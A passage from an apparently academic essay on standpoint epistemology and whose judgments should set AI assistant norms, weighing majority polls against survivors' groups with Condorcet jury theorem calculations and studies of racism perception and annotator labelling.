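The debate over allies raises the same question. Holly Lawford-Smith and William Tuckwell define an ally as a privileged person who acts against a group's oppression with the group's authorisation and with appropriate deference to it. The ally has authorisation by default if she is only passing on what members have already said, and otherwise needs some member to tell her to act. They don't think deference requires her to believe whatever she hears. A good ally sometimes challenges members, as a good friend would, when a mistake would have serious consequences.

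Larson thinks this leaves out what allies can learn. Larson draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey to argue that people who talk and listen properly can build an account of events together, and that the listener can gain secondhand knowledge with the same content as the speaker's firsthand knowledge. So Larson requires an ally to have critical consciousness, to talk with and listen to members, and to act for those reasons. An ally who does this can achieve a standpoint, though not automatically.

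Larson's main example is Dror's thought experiment about Jane, an extremely well-informed white activist, and her Black colleague Chloe. Chloe is Jane's equal as a student, social scientist and activist, and also knows what racial oppression feels like. Larson agrees with Dror that this knowledge seldom helps to explain how racism works, and so sees no reason to deny that Jane has a standpoint. If the two produced conflicting plans, Larson would treat their disagreement like any other between equally qualified people, except that Chloe might know better when a plan depends on how something feels.

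This shows that an outsider could have a standpoint, but we can't conclude much from it about ordinary allies, because hardly anyone is like Jane. Larson says that people have critical consciousness once they know that a group is oppressed, which is an easy requirement to meet. Most employees of an AI company would meet it for women with controlling partners, and some of them would still write a bad norm.

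Tilton and Toole explain better why the difference matters in practice. They discuss an example from the philosophers Pearlman and Williams in which a non-binary person tells a cis person (someone whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth) that it is harmful to mark gender-neutral bathrooms with mermaids or aliens. Pearlman and Williams think the listener should normally accept this without needing reasons, because the speaker has more relevant expertise. Tilton and Toole reply that the listener would then have one correct belief but couldn't defend it to anyone else or recognise a similar harm in a different form. They think the listener should give the speaker's testimony special weight and also ask why the signs are harmful.

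A developer's staff might learn from a survivors' group that a reply shouldn't call a user's partner controlling in its opening line. If they know only the rule, they may put the same words in the second paragraph or in the title of the saved conversation. They will think of both places if they also know that the partner may see the screen.

Tilton and Toole accept some deference. They are happy to defer to climate scientists because they could in principle learn the science but lack the time. A developer with a deadline might defer to the survivors' group for the same reason, as long as nobody assumes the staff couldn't understand the answer.

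### How to recognise a standpoint

That suggestion assumes the developer can tell which group has a standpoint worth deferring to. Toole concedes that it is difficult to say how to identify who has achieved one, and leaves the problem to others. She offers the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists active from about 1974 to 1980, as a clear case. Its 1977 statement criticised both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black Nationalist movement for what they overlooked.

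It is a good example, but we recognise it partly because decades of later work have agreed with the Collective. Someone who met the group in 1975 would have had to judge it without that help. The example also shows that a standpoint on one form of oppression may leave someone ignorant of another. Tilton argues that Susan Brownmiller made her mistake because reflecting on her experience as a woman had taught her little about racism. Asking whether someone has a standpoint is therefore too crude unless we also ask what it is a standpoint on.

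Tilton admits that it is hard to judge who has reached a standpoint, and points out that it is just as hard for marginalised people as for outsiders. She also says that people can strive for a standpoint whether or not anyone can make that judgement. That is true, but it doesn't help an organiser choosing twenty participants. More usefully, she suggests in a note looking at the work someone has done, which even a person without a standpoint can assess fairly easily.

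The work is a proxy for the standpoint, though, just as membership was a proxy for experience, and it can fail. Ortega's white feminists had done a lot of the reading without gaining the standpoint. Groups can also fail in ways that their own method hides from them. If a member tells Sarachild's group that she is content with her marriage, the others can treat this as one of the listed ways in which women avoid the truth. Sometimes they would be right, but if they did it every time, they could never discover that they had generalised too far. It is therefore understandable that some critics suspect that achieving a standpoint just means agreeing with people who already claim to have one. Milanovich answers that a standpoint is never finished and stays open to revision. This is a good description of how a group ought to behave, but an organiser would have to find out whether a particular group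 does.

She could find out some of it by asking. If a standpoint includes understanding how one's earlier beliefs came about, a woman who has one should be able to say what she used to think about her partner, why it seemed obvious, and what changed her mind. A woman who had spent months in a consciousness-raising group would have much more to say about what changed her mind than someone who left her partner a year ago and still thinks she was unlucky.

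But so would an incel, who could probably explain at length how he came to see through feminism. So the organiser should also ask what each of them has changed their mind about since then, and who persuaded them. The woman might say she used to think every controlling man checks his partner's phone, until another member described a man who never touched her phone but counted the miles on her car.

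## Majority opinion or achieved standpoint: who speaks for a marginalised group

An organiser who asks people how they changed their minds about controlling partners still has to judge their answers, and her own education will affect which answers sound thoughtful to her. For roughly this reason, Liam Kofi Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, thinks standpoint theory would be better off without the achievement thesis.

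Bright objects that if achieving a standpoint means coming to the right understanding of a group's position, somebody has already decided what the right understanding is. In practice that person is likely to be an academic, so achieving a standpoint means coming "to agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". A woman who has thought about her marriage for twenty years and reached a different conclusion is told that she has more work to do. Academics can then announce what marginalised people think without finding out. Bright calls this "car window sociology", a phrase he borrows from Du Bois for opinions about a neighbourhood formed while driving through it.

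An AI company could do the same by hiring a consultant with a doctorate in gender studies to report the standpoint of women with controlling partners on a proposed norm. If a woman with such a partner objected, the consultant could reply that she hasn't achieved the standpoint yet, so no objection from her could show that the consultant was wrong. This differs from elite capture, because Bright's elites needn't belong to the marginalised group.

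Bright's alternative, which he calls naive, is that a group's standpoint on a question is whatever would win a majority vote among everyone who is affected by the matter and marginalised by oppression. Nobody actually holds this vote, though a good poll could estimate the result. He is open to requiring a supermajority or counting votes in some more complicated way. He admits that his view involves a minimal threshold of validation by the group, which someone might call an achievement, but he doesn't require the group or its leader to endorse any particular proposition.

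The leader Bright has in mind resembles an effective union representative, who takes the members' pay demand to management even when she privately thinks it is foolish. Bright thinks such a leader shouldn't simply promote whatever she believes to be true.

The argument so far settles only whose opinion counts as the group's. Bright also claims that outsiders ought to defer to the majority view on questions that matter to the group, under conditions he thinks often hold under real oppression. His reason for expecting the majority to be right comes from an eighteenth-century theorem about voting.

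### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and the votes are independent, so that learning how one person voted tells you nothing about whether another voted correctly. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

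$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. With three voters at *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. Condorcet's theorem is that as the group grows, the majority's reliability rises toward certainty if *p* is above one half and falls steadily if *p* is below one half.

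*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that voters needn't be equally competent; if their votes are independent, an average competence above one half is enough under mild conditions. This helps Bright's argument, since members of an oppressed group differ in how well they understand their situation.

Suppose 101 women who have had controlling partners vote on whether an AI assistant should mention a partner's controlling behaviour when a woman asks how to be less "difficult". If each has a 55% chance of choosing the better norm, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time. With 1,001 women, that rises to about 99.9%.

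Now suppose that many of them have absorbed the idea that a woman who minds her partner reading her messages must have something to hide. This moves one woman in ten from the better norm to the worse one, and *p* falls to 0.45. The majority of 101 women is then right about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost never. Nobody in either poll would notice anything wrong. Each woman is, on average, only slightly less likely to be right than before, but the idea pushes their answers in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel and adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

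*Empiricism is a Standpoint Epistemology* (2018), a blog post by Bright, points to the division of labour, which gives marginalised people information and incentives to learn that others lack. That supports the inversion thesis, but the thesis only compares groups. It doesn't show that members of a marginalised group will choose the better norm more than half the time. If women who have had controlling partners choose the better norm 45% of the time and everyone else does so 30% of the time, the women are better placed, but a majority of them will still usually be wrong. A developer would do better to poll them than the public, but that isn't a reason to treat the result as settled.

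The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a certain reply leads to more violence is such a question, even if nobody knows the answer. It is less obvious that there is a correct answer to how much risk a woman should accept to be told the truth.

### Shared causes of error

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never meet may still have seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts, so whatever misled one of them is likely to have misled the others. Women whose partners all tell them they are oversensitive share a cause of error even if they have never spoken to each other. The same would be true of women who all lacked the concept of sexual harassment before it had a name.

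Suppose a developer polls women with controlling partners. On three quarters of the questions it might ask, the women choose correctly 55% of the time. On the other quarter, a common belief misleads them and they choose correctly 45% of the time. Their average competence is 52.5%. Someone who knew only that average and assumed independent votes would expect a majority of 1,001 women to be right about 94% of the time. The true figure is 75%, and a larger sample would not improve it, because the majority is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second.

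Dietrich (2008) shows that this is a general difficulty with the theorem. If we hold the common causes fixed, here by considering the misleading questions separately, we can treat the votes as independent, but competence falls below one half on some questions. If we average over all the questions, competence looks fine but independence fails. In Dietrich's analysis, no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both premises at once.

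This doesn't defeat Bright's case, because the Stanford entry describes a weaker premise, on which voters' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The invented questions meet this premise, and larger groups still do better under it, though they never become infallible. Bright could accept a majority that is right three times in four, and a developer's own staff might well do worse. But the claim is now about averages over many questions, and the developer has only one question to decide.

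*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes a more drastic suggestion. It argues that the theorem's conclusion is highly unlikely to hold for independent voters unless more rational voters get extra weight, with everyone keeping a weight of at least one. Applied to a marginalised group, this might look like a compromise in which every member votes but those who have thought hardest about their oppression count for more. But somebody has to set the weights, and Bright would presumably worry that this would fall to academics.

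### Milanovich's objections

Kai Milanovich, who defends the achievement thesis against Bright, argues first that a majority can hold bad ideology, which may include misinformation, nationalist rhetoric and damaging beliefs about another marginalised group. On Bright's definition, whatever the majority believes is the group's standpoint, and a leader who represents that standpoint can't challenge it. Milanovich cites an example from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan about a woman in rural India whose husband is violent. She talks to people in her community and comes to believe that his violence is normal, so consulting others leaves her worse informed.

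Bright can reasonably reply that his case for deference depends on conditions. Where bad ideology has pushed competence below one half, the conditions fail and outsiders have no reason to defer, although the leader may still have a duty to represent her members. But somebody then has to decide whether the conditions hold. If the developer decides that a majority is too misled to deserve deference, she makes the kind of judgment about other people's understanding that Bright wanted to avoid. She makes it about the whole group, whereas the achievement thesis asks her to make it about particular people.

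Milanovich also objects that a tally doesn't show how people came to hold their beliefs. The historian Joan Scott warned in 1991 that when scholars treat experience as the foundation of knowledge, they stop asking what shaped the experience. Alison Jaggar had made a similar point about surveys in 1983, arguing that nobody discovers the standpoint of women by asking women under male dominance what they believe.

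Suppose 60 of the 101 women say the assistant should simply answer the question and not mention the partner's control. Some may fear that he will read the reply and punish them for it. Others may think he is right and that they really are difficult. Both groups vote the same way, but the fear is a reason to raise the subject more discreetly, while the self-blame is part of the reason to raise it. A pollster should also ask the women for their reasons. That would bring out the fear fairly well but the self-blame much less well, because a woman who blames herself will probably say she chose the norm that gives good advice.

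Milanovich responds to the charge of elitism by arguing that Bright mistakes achievement for arriving at a fixed view approved in advance. Feminists had a standpoint in the 1970s and have one today, but the analysis has changed in between, so there was never a finished doctrine to agree with. Milanovich adds that a standpoint that doesn't fit the experience of the group's members is empirically inadequate and therefore can't be critical. On this view, the consultant with the doctorate can't dismiss the woman who objects, because her objection counts as evidence that the consultant's analysis is wrong.

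In Milanovich's account, what counts as an achievement depends largely on the standards of the community doing the deliberating. This answers the claim that achievement has to be elitist, but it does less to show that achievement isn't elitist in practice. Milanovich more or less admits this by saying that the theory alone can't guarantee against exclusion. Members of a survivors' group can correct one another from experience, but Bright's objection seems to apply in full to a university seminar.

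A reviewer raised a related problem with Milanovich. If oppression distorts people's beliefs, who recognises the distortion, and why isn't that recognition distorted too? Milanovich replies that people recognise oppression together, and that nobody does so from an undistorted position. That is probably true, but members of a group could still persuade each other of something false.

### Better judgment against less independent votes

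Consciousness-raising is supposed to make people better judges of their situation, which in Condorcet's terms means raising *p*, the probability that each person judges correctly. It also gives them the same concepts and lets persuasive members influence the rest, so their votes become less independent. Whether a discussion makes the majority more likely to be right depends on how large each effect is.

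*Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) models the correlation between votes when an opinion leader influences the voters. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise follows her own judgment. In the simplest version, the leader and each voter judging alone are right with the same probability *p*. A voter is then right with probability *p* + π(1 − *p*) if the leader is right, and *p*(1 − π) if the leader is wrong. Over both cases she is still right with probability *p*, so copying makes no individual voter less accurate. But two voters are now both right with probability *p*² + π²*p*(1 − *p*), compared with *p*² for independent voters. Dividing the excess by the variance of a single vote, *p*(1 − *p*), gives a correlation of π² between two votes.

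The probability that the majority is right then becomes

$$p\,P_n\big(p + \pi(1-p)\big) + (1-p)\,P_n\big(p(1-\pi)\big)$$

The 101 women each choose correctly 55% of the time and vote independently, so their majority is right about 84% of the time. If discussion raised their individual accuracy to 65%, that would be a big improvement.

| Chance of copying the leader | Correlation between two votes | Majority of 101 is right |
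|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 65% |

Discussion helps as long as the chance of copying stays below about 0.22. Above that, the majority does worse than it would have without discussion, even though each woman in it has become a better judge. If discussion had raised competence only to 0.60, the break-even point would be about 0.14. These are small amounts of copying, and a correlation of 0.09 between votes would be hard to notice in a meeting.

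In a very large group, the majority stays reliable only if voters would mostly be right even when the leader is wrong, which requires *p*(1 − π) to exceed one half. The copying chance this allows rises with competence, from about 0.09 at a competence of 0.55 to about 0.23 at 0.65 and about 0.38 at 0.8. Above that limit, the majority is right exactly as often as the leader, so the other voters do not make it more accurate.

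The result is very different for people whose competence starts below one half. At a competence of 0.45, the independent majority is right only 16% of the time. If discussion raises their competence to 0.65 and makes them copy a leader 30% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. Even if they learn nothing and start copying a leader who is no better than they are, the figure rises to about 45%, because that leader is right far more often than the independent majority. So the case for discussion is strongest where bad ideology is strongest, provided the discussion weakens it. If the discussion resembles the one in Srinivasan's example, and lowers women's competence from 0.55 to 0.45 while they copy 30% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 45%.

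Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, illustrate the benefit of deliberation without an opinion leader. In one example, the probability that voters' competence is below one half falls from 0.7 before deliberation to 0.3 after it. If the votes are otherwise independent, the majority in a very large group would be right about 30% of the time before deliberation and 70% after. The numbers are illustrative, so they show how discussion could help but not how often it does.

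Two assumptions in the table favour discussion. The first is that the leader is as good a judge as the other members, which needn't be true of the member who talks most. If she were always wrong, the break-even point at a competence of 0.65 would fall from 0.22 to about 0.15. The second is that there are only two options, whereas a panel will often be choosing among several drafts of a norm. Karge gives an example with 100 voters and five options. Voters are on average 30 percentage points more likely to approve the right option than any other, and 10% of the time they copy a leader who is right half the time. The guaranteed minimum chance of success is only 48%, though the real chance could be much higher.

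### The poll and the survivors' group

Suppose the developer has polled 101 people who have had controlling partners, and 60 of them want the assistant to answer the question as asked. An organised survivors' group of eleven wants it to mention the messages and the money. On Bright's view, the poll gives the standpoint of the affected people, and the group is a small minority with firm opinions. On Milanovich's view, the group may have a standpoint, and the poll shows what people believe before anyone has asked them why they believe it.

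The poll's result depends heavily on whom the organiser reaches. If women who have left a controlling partner choose the better norm 70% of the time, and women still living with one choose it 40% of the time, average competence is 0.55 when half of those polled have left. When only one in six has left, it is 0.45, and the expected majority favours the worse norm. If the organiser screens people by asking whether they have had a controlling partner, she will miss those who don't think of their partner that way, and so will unintentionally apply an achievement test. If she instead asks whether a partner has checked their phone or rationed their money, she will reach more of them, but on these numbers the majority will be less reliable. Bright would have to include them, since they are certainly affected.

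If she had no opinion beforehand and were sure that competence was 0.55 and the votes were independent, a vote of 60 to 41 should make her about 98% confident that the majority was right. If she instead thinks there is a one in four chance that a shared belief has pushed competence down to 0.45, her confidence should be only about 74%. If she thinks 0.55 and 0.45 are equally likely, the poll gives her no evidence about which norm is better. A wider margin wouldn't help much, because on these assumptions her confidence in the majority can't exceed her confidence that its members haven't been misled.

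The survivors' group also has a weakness, because its members may copy its founder. If eleven women choose independently and are each right 70% of the time, their majority will be right about 92% of the time, which beats the poll at its best. If each of them copies the founder 30% of the time, the figure drops to about 83%, roughly level with the poll. If they always copy her, the majority is right only as often as she is.

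So the developer needs to find out whether a shared mistake is affecting the people in the poll, and how far the members of the group have merely followed one another. She can't choose between the poll and the group by asking which kind of body has authority.

Some of the disagreement may be about facts that people know without having interpreted them, such as how often he read her conversations and what he did when he found something he disliked. The poll is better for these questions because 101 partners are more informative than eleven. If hardly any of them looked at the phone again after the first month, the group's fear of discovery matters less than its members think.

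The developer could then give the people in the poll the group's reasons in writing, without saying who holds them, and ask them to vote again in private. This keeps the arguments and removes most of the pressure to copy. If many change their vote and can explain why, they had probably overlooked something the first time. Someone may also give a reason the group had missed. She might need to keep the peace for three more months while she saves a deposit, and want advice on how to do that. The group should hear this reason too, and if it dismissed it as self-deception, it would be behaving as Bright fears. The developer could also ask a second survivors' group that has never met the first. If it reached the same view, that would be better evidence than the agreement of eleven friends, although both groups may have read the same books.

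The most direct evidence would be what happens to women after each kind of reply, but it is also the hardest to get. It would be unethical for the company to test a reply that it suspects will get women hurt, and it can't safely send a follow-up survey to someone whose partner reads her messages. It could ask women who have left their partners what such a reply would have done, but that sample excludes everyone who stayed.

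Even with complete evidence, both sides could agree that mentioning the control leads a few more women to leave and a few more to have a terrible evening, and still disagree about whether that is worth it. Condorcet's theorem gives the majority no special authority on that question, and a survivors' group can't claim to have discovered the answer either. But the majority has a claim to decide which risks people in its position should run, and Bright's union representative is the right person to make that claim. If the company still adopts the group's norm, it can say that it found the group's reasons better, but it can't honestly say that people with controlling partners asked for the norm.

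## Evidence on whether position or reflection changes judgment

A developer choosing between a poll of people with controlling partners and a small survivors' group would want to know how often each is right. The accuracy figures used to compare them were invented, and real ones are hard to get. A researcher would need people who differ in social location, or in how much critical work they have done on it, and a way to find the right answer without relying on the people being tested.

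Without an independent standard of this kind, researchers can't tell which of two disagreeing groups judges better. For example, they would need separate research on how officers treat drivers to determine whether Black or white respondents to Pew's poll on police fairness were right.

The problem is worse for AI behaviour norms, because the standard is usually people's judgments. Companies and researchers pay annotators to label texts, for example as harmful or harmless, and often treat the majority's label as correct, or "ground truth". Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers that involve annotation. They argue that researchers create ground truth through their choices about whom to hire, how to phrase the task and how to combine the answers.

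Suppose 20 of 100 annotators belong to the group that a post is about. Of these, 18 call it harmful, while 70 of the other 80 call it harmless. If the overall majority sets the correct label, 10% of the members and 87.5% of the outsiders are right. If the group's own majority sets it, 90% of the members and 12.5% of the outsiders are right. The annotators' answers are the same in both cases, so the choice of standard determines which group looks more competent.

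Psychologists can avoid this circle when they ask about things that historians have already documented.

### Knowledge of past racism

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Pew asked Americans whether the disaster showed that racial inequality was still a problem. Salter (2008) reports in *Perception of Racism in Ambiguous Events* that 71% of Black respondents and 32% of white respondents said it did. Salter criticizes psychologists for mostly attributing such gaps to something about Black Americans, such as a wish to protect their self-esteem by blaming prejudice, or an expectation of being mistreated.

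One experiment she discusses, by Johnson and colleagues in 2003, seems to support the second explanation. Black students were more likely than white students to think that a person who had acted in an ambiguously racist way was racist, but only when the researchers supplied cues that the behaviour didn't reflect the person's real feelings. The Black students were mistaken by the standard the researchers stipulated, which takes the cues at face value. But people who have said something racist often claim that they didn't mean it, and someone who has learned to discount that claim may usually be right to do so.

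White Americans also have motives that could distort how much racism they see. Salter cites two experiments by Adams, Tormala and O'Brien in which white participants perceived more racism after an exercise that made them feel more secure about themselves. This suggests some had been overlooking it to protect their self-image. Either group could have reasons to get the answer wrong, so evidence about motives doesn't settle which is more accurate.

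An earlier study had asked people how familiar they were with documented cases of the American government harming Black people. Black participants claimed more familiarity, and this helped to explain why they found new accusations more plausible. Salter points out that a person who believes every accusation would also claim to be familiar with the true ones. The remedy is to mix invented events with real ones and count both kinds of answer. Psychologists call this signal detection, and its usual measure of accuracy is

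$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of real events that a person accepts as real, *F* is the share of invented events she accepts as real, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 80% of the real events and 30% of the invented ones scores about 1.4. Someone who accepts 90% of both scores 0, because she can't tell them apart.

Nelson, Adams and Salter used this method in *The Marley Hypothesis* (2013). They gave a true-or-false history test to 199 white and 74 Black students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*. The white students attended a Midwestern university, and the Black students attended two historically Black universities. The white students were worse at telling real events from invented ones and perceived less present-day racism,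 both in single incidents and in society as a whole.

Differences in historical knowledge also statistically accounted for part of the gap in perceived racism between Black and white students. Motives probably contributed too, because the gap in perceived racism in society was wider among students who considered their racial identity more relevant.

This is fairly good evidence for the inversion thesis. But the researchers had an independent standard only for the history test, not for how much racism there is today, so they had to assume that people who know more about past racism judge the present better. That seems reasonable, though noticing racism now could also lead people to read about its past.

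A historically Black university may also teach more of this history, so the students differed in more than race. Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, therefore compared white and Black students at a single, racially diverse university. Again, the white students knew less about past racism, and this helped to explain why more of them denied that racism is systemic.

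*Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (2018), by Strickhouser, Zell and Harris, reports two replications in another kind of institution and another region. The difference in historical knowledge between white and Black participants was much smaller than in the earlier work and not statistically significant in either replication, so it couldn't explain why the groups perceived different amounts of racism. They suggest that the institution or the region may have affected the results.

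If they are right, the advantage depends on what the people around someone teach and talk about, so an organiser can't assume it exists wherever she recruits. She could give candidates a short history test, which would be a better guide than race to how much history they know.

Zell and Lesick found a similar gap among white Americans in two preregistered studies, described in *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022). They gave a 16-item quiz to 463 people in total. White Republicans knew less about historical racism than white Democrats and perceived less racism in the present. The Democrats can't have learned that history from being the targets of racism. In an interview for PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism*, Zell suggested that the media they follow may cover the subject more often. He also said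 the studies couldn't show whether knowing the history caused people to perceive more racism, because they didn't manipulate what participants knew.

Bonam and colleagues ran an experiment in their second study. *Ignoring history, denying racism* reports that a lesson on the history of racism made participants more willing to acknowledge systemic racism, though some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The result fits Dror's view that outsiders can get the relevant evidence too. It also gives some support to the achievement thesis, since people changed their judgment by learning something about power. However, they learned it from a lesson rather than through struggle or a group.

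### Disadvantaged people who defend the system

The automatic privilege thesis implies that no member of an oppressed group will sincerely accept the excuses for the oppression. System justification theory, which the psychologist John Jost and others developed, predicts nearly the opposite. According to the theory, people are motivated to see their society as fair. In one version, this motive can be strongest in the people it disadvantages most, because they have the most discomfort to explain away.

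In 2003, Jost and colleagues found some support for this in American surveys. Low-income respondents were more likely than high-income respondents to believe that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard. Low-income respondents and African Americans were also more likely than others to favour limits on the right of citizens and the media to criticise the government.

In 2013, Mark Brandt tested the stronger version, that low-status people are more likely than high-status people to regard the system as legitimate. He used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, which together had 151,794 respondents. On average, low-status people were about as likely to regard it as legitimate, or less likely, and Brandt concluded that the effect was not robust. Some disadvantaged people do defend the arrangements that harm them, which is enough to refute the universal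 version of automatic privilege. But disadvantaged people in general don't seem more likely to do this than others, so this evidence doesn't refute the inversion thesis.

The questions in these surveys have no established correct answers either. Economists disagree about how far large pay differences are needed to make people work, so a poor respondent who thinks they are necessary is not clearly mistaken. The surveys also can't show whether a respondent's belief that the system is fair would survive discussion with other people in the same position.

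### Case histories from psychiatry

Standpoint theorists usually defend the achievement thesis with case histories of people who had both the relevant experience and a critical understanding of it, and who changed a field. Psychiatry is a good source of such cases because many former patients have organised, compared their treatment and gone on to do research.

Judi Chamberlin, who helped found the Mental Patients' Liberation Front in Boston, wrote that many patients still felt they had deserved what happened to them in hospital. In consciousness-raising groups, they described bad experiences they had never discussed before and connected them with the way psychiatry can be used to control people. Chamberlin reported that they gained strength and self-respect. Their judgment changed in the way the achievement thesis predicts, but her account has no comparison group and relies on her own view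 of which beliefs were mistaken.

A 2003 review of research on electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass an electric current through a patient's brain to treat severe depression, comes closer to a test. Diana Rose and colleagues, a team that included people who had used mental health services, wrote it. Unlike earlier reviewers, they included interviews and reports from outside academic journals. They found that a smaller proportion of patients felt they had benefited than earlier reviews had suggested. They also found that memory loss and whether patients had really consented were central concerns, which earlier reviews had neglected.

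Patients are the authority on whether they feel a treatment helped them, so this case has something close to an independent standard, and the earlier reviewers had apparently missed part of the evidence. But the case doesn't show whether the difference came from who did the review or how they did it, since psychiatrists who had included the same interviews might have reached the same result. A standpoint theorist could fairly reply that psychiatrists hadn't thought to include them, which supports Wylie's modest claim that people with a stake in a question may look for evidence that others ignore.

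The psychologist Carol Gilligan is a more mixed case. She had worked for Lawrence Kohlberg, whose scale of moral development ranked reasoning from rules above reasoning from relationships. Struck that boys tended to score higher than girls, she rejected the scale and built a research programme around care. But Lawrence Walker reviewed the research in 1984 and found few differences between the sexes on tests of Kohlberg's kind. Gilligan seems to have been right that the scale undervalued a way of reasoning, but mostly wrong that this put girls at a disadvantage.

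Other people found her mistake because they could count the scores. Lists of cases in which a standpoint improved a science usually omit such counts, as well as failed proposals from people with a standpoint, so they show that a standpoint can help but not how often it does.

### Who labels a post as hate speech

Research on AI labelling can offer larger samples, but it rarely has known correct answers to check the labels against. In a 2016 study, Zeerak Waseem compared crowd workers' labels for tweets with those of feminist and anti-racist activists, who are a rough stand-in for people with an achieved standpoint. The crowd workers labelled tweets as hate speech more often than the activists did. A classifier trained on the activists' labels performed better than one trained on the crowd workers' labels.

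This is suggestive, but a classifier learns consistent labels more easily than erratic ones, whether or not the consistent labels are correct. The activists had presumably thought more about what counts as sexism or racism, and may simply have applied a definition more consistently. Waseem's study is also ten years old. The systems of that time only sorted texts into categories, while a current AI assistant has to decide how to answer them.

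Most later research has compared annotators by demographic group. *The Consensus Trap* reports that annotators are significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, as the situated knowledge thesis would predict. But *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) cites work by Fleisig and colleagues showing that demographic attributes predict an individual's labels poorly. It also cites Orlikowski and colleagues, who made much better predictions from a person's earlier labels than from their demographics. Hu and Collier (2024) found that demographic attributes account for less than a tenth of the variation in labels in existing datasets.

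The two findings are compatible. Suppose 60% of a group's members and 50% of outsiders would flag a post, and half of the annotators are members. Someone who predicts that every annotator will flag it is right 55% of the time. Learning who is a member doesn't make her more accurate, even though the groups differ, because she can still be right about only 60% of members and 50% of outsiders.

### Reflection before labelling

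Munir and colleagues suspected that a person's experience may make little difference to how she labels something unless she has it in mind at the time. In an experiment published in October 2026, they separated recruiting people who had a particular experience from getting them to think about it.

They generated 30 short posts on immigration, religion and gender, and kept only those where a reader's experience was likely to matter. Each post had to look like ordinary comment to a reader who didn't know the background, but read differently to someone who had lived in its target's position. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." They excluded slurs, calls for harm, and posts that almost everyone would find toxic.

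The 104 participants, who lived in the United States or Canada, each labelled ten posts on one subject, for a total of 1,040 labels. Half had relevant direct experience, according to the recruitment site's records. This meant being a migrant for immigration, belonging to a minority faith for religion, and being a woman, non-binary or not heterosexual for gender. The comparison group for gender was heterosexual men.

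Sixty participants, drawn equally from the two halves, went through a stage of guided reflection before they labelled anything. It worked like this:

1. They said what connected them to the subject and for how long.
2. They read a short scene, such as a heated town meeting about housing for migrants.
3. A language model asked them about their own lives in a conversation of at most five turns. It had instructions to cover matters such as class, language, race and disability without naming them.
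4. The model turned their answers into a first-person story, on average 174 words long, which they could check and reread while labelling.

The other 44 labelled the same posts without the scene, the conversation or the story, and nobody told them beforehand that the study was about lived experience. Everyone rated each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), gave reasons in at least 50 words, and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant their own identity or experience had felt.

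| Participants | Harm rating without reflection | Harm rating after reflection | Relevance without reflection | Relevance after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited for relevant experience | 2.88 | 3.16 | 3.20 | 3.51 |
| Not recruited for it | 2.68 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 3.19 |

Recruiting for experience made the posts feel more relevant but had no detectable effect on the harm ratings. Across both conditions, people with relevant experience rated the posts only about 0.13 points more harmful on average, which is well within chance (*p* = .61). Reflection modestly raised the harm ratings, by 0.34 points overall, from 2.78 to 3.12 (*p* = .029). About five times in eight, a randomly chosen person who had reflected would have a higher average rating than a randomly chosen person who had not. The share of "clearly harmful" labels rose from 9.5% to 17.3%.

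The gain in harm ratings was larger among people without the relevant experience (0.40) than among those with it (0.28). Munir and colleagues emphasize this difference, but the evidence for it is weak. Judging from the *p*-value, the overall gain has a standard error of about 0.16. The standard error for the difference in gains between two halves of the sample is about twice that, so a difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance.

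The written reasons provide better evidence. Munir and colleagues coded 240 of them, from 24 participants. With reflection, the share that mentioned some aspect of their own lives rose from 10% to 48% among people without the relevant experience, and from 37% to 57% among those recruited for it. People often drew on something the recruiters hadn't asked about. Some heterosexual men who labelled posts about gender, for instance, explained their readings by their class or the region where they grew up.

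A recruitment form that asks about a single kind of experience misses things like these and also misclassifies people. Of the 12 participants the researchers recruited as having no relevant religious experience, 5 said when asked that they had direct personal experience. The two halves therefore differed less than intended, which weakens the finding that recruitment made no difference to the harm ratings.

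### Why agreement fell

If reflection had taught everyone to recognise the same harm, their labels should have become more alike. Instead they spread out. Munir and colleagues measured the spread on each post by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who chose the *i*th point on the scale. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees and about 2.32 if the answers divide equally over the five points. The average was 1.88 without reflection and 2.05 with it, so both groups were already closer to an even scatter than to agreement. A little of the increase is an artefact. Entropy comes out too low in small samples, and only 20 people labelled each immigration post without reflection, against 36 with it. But by the standard approximation this explains only about 0.02 of the difference of 0.17.

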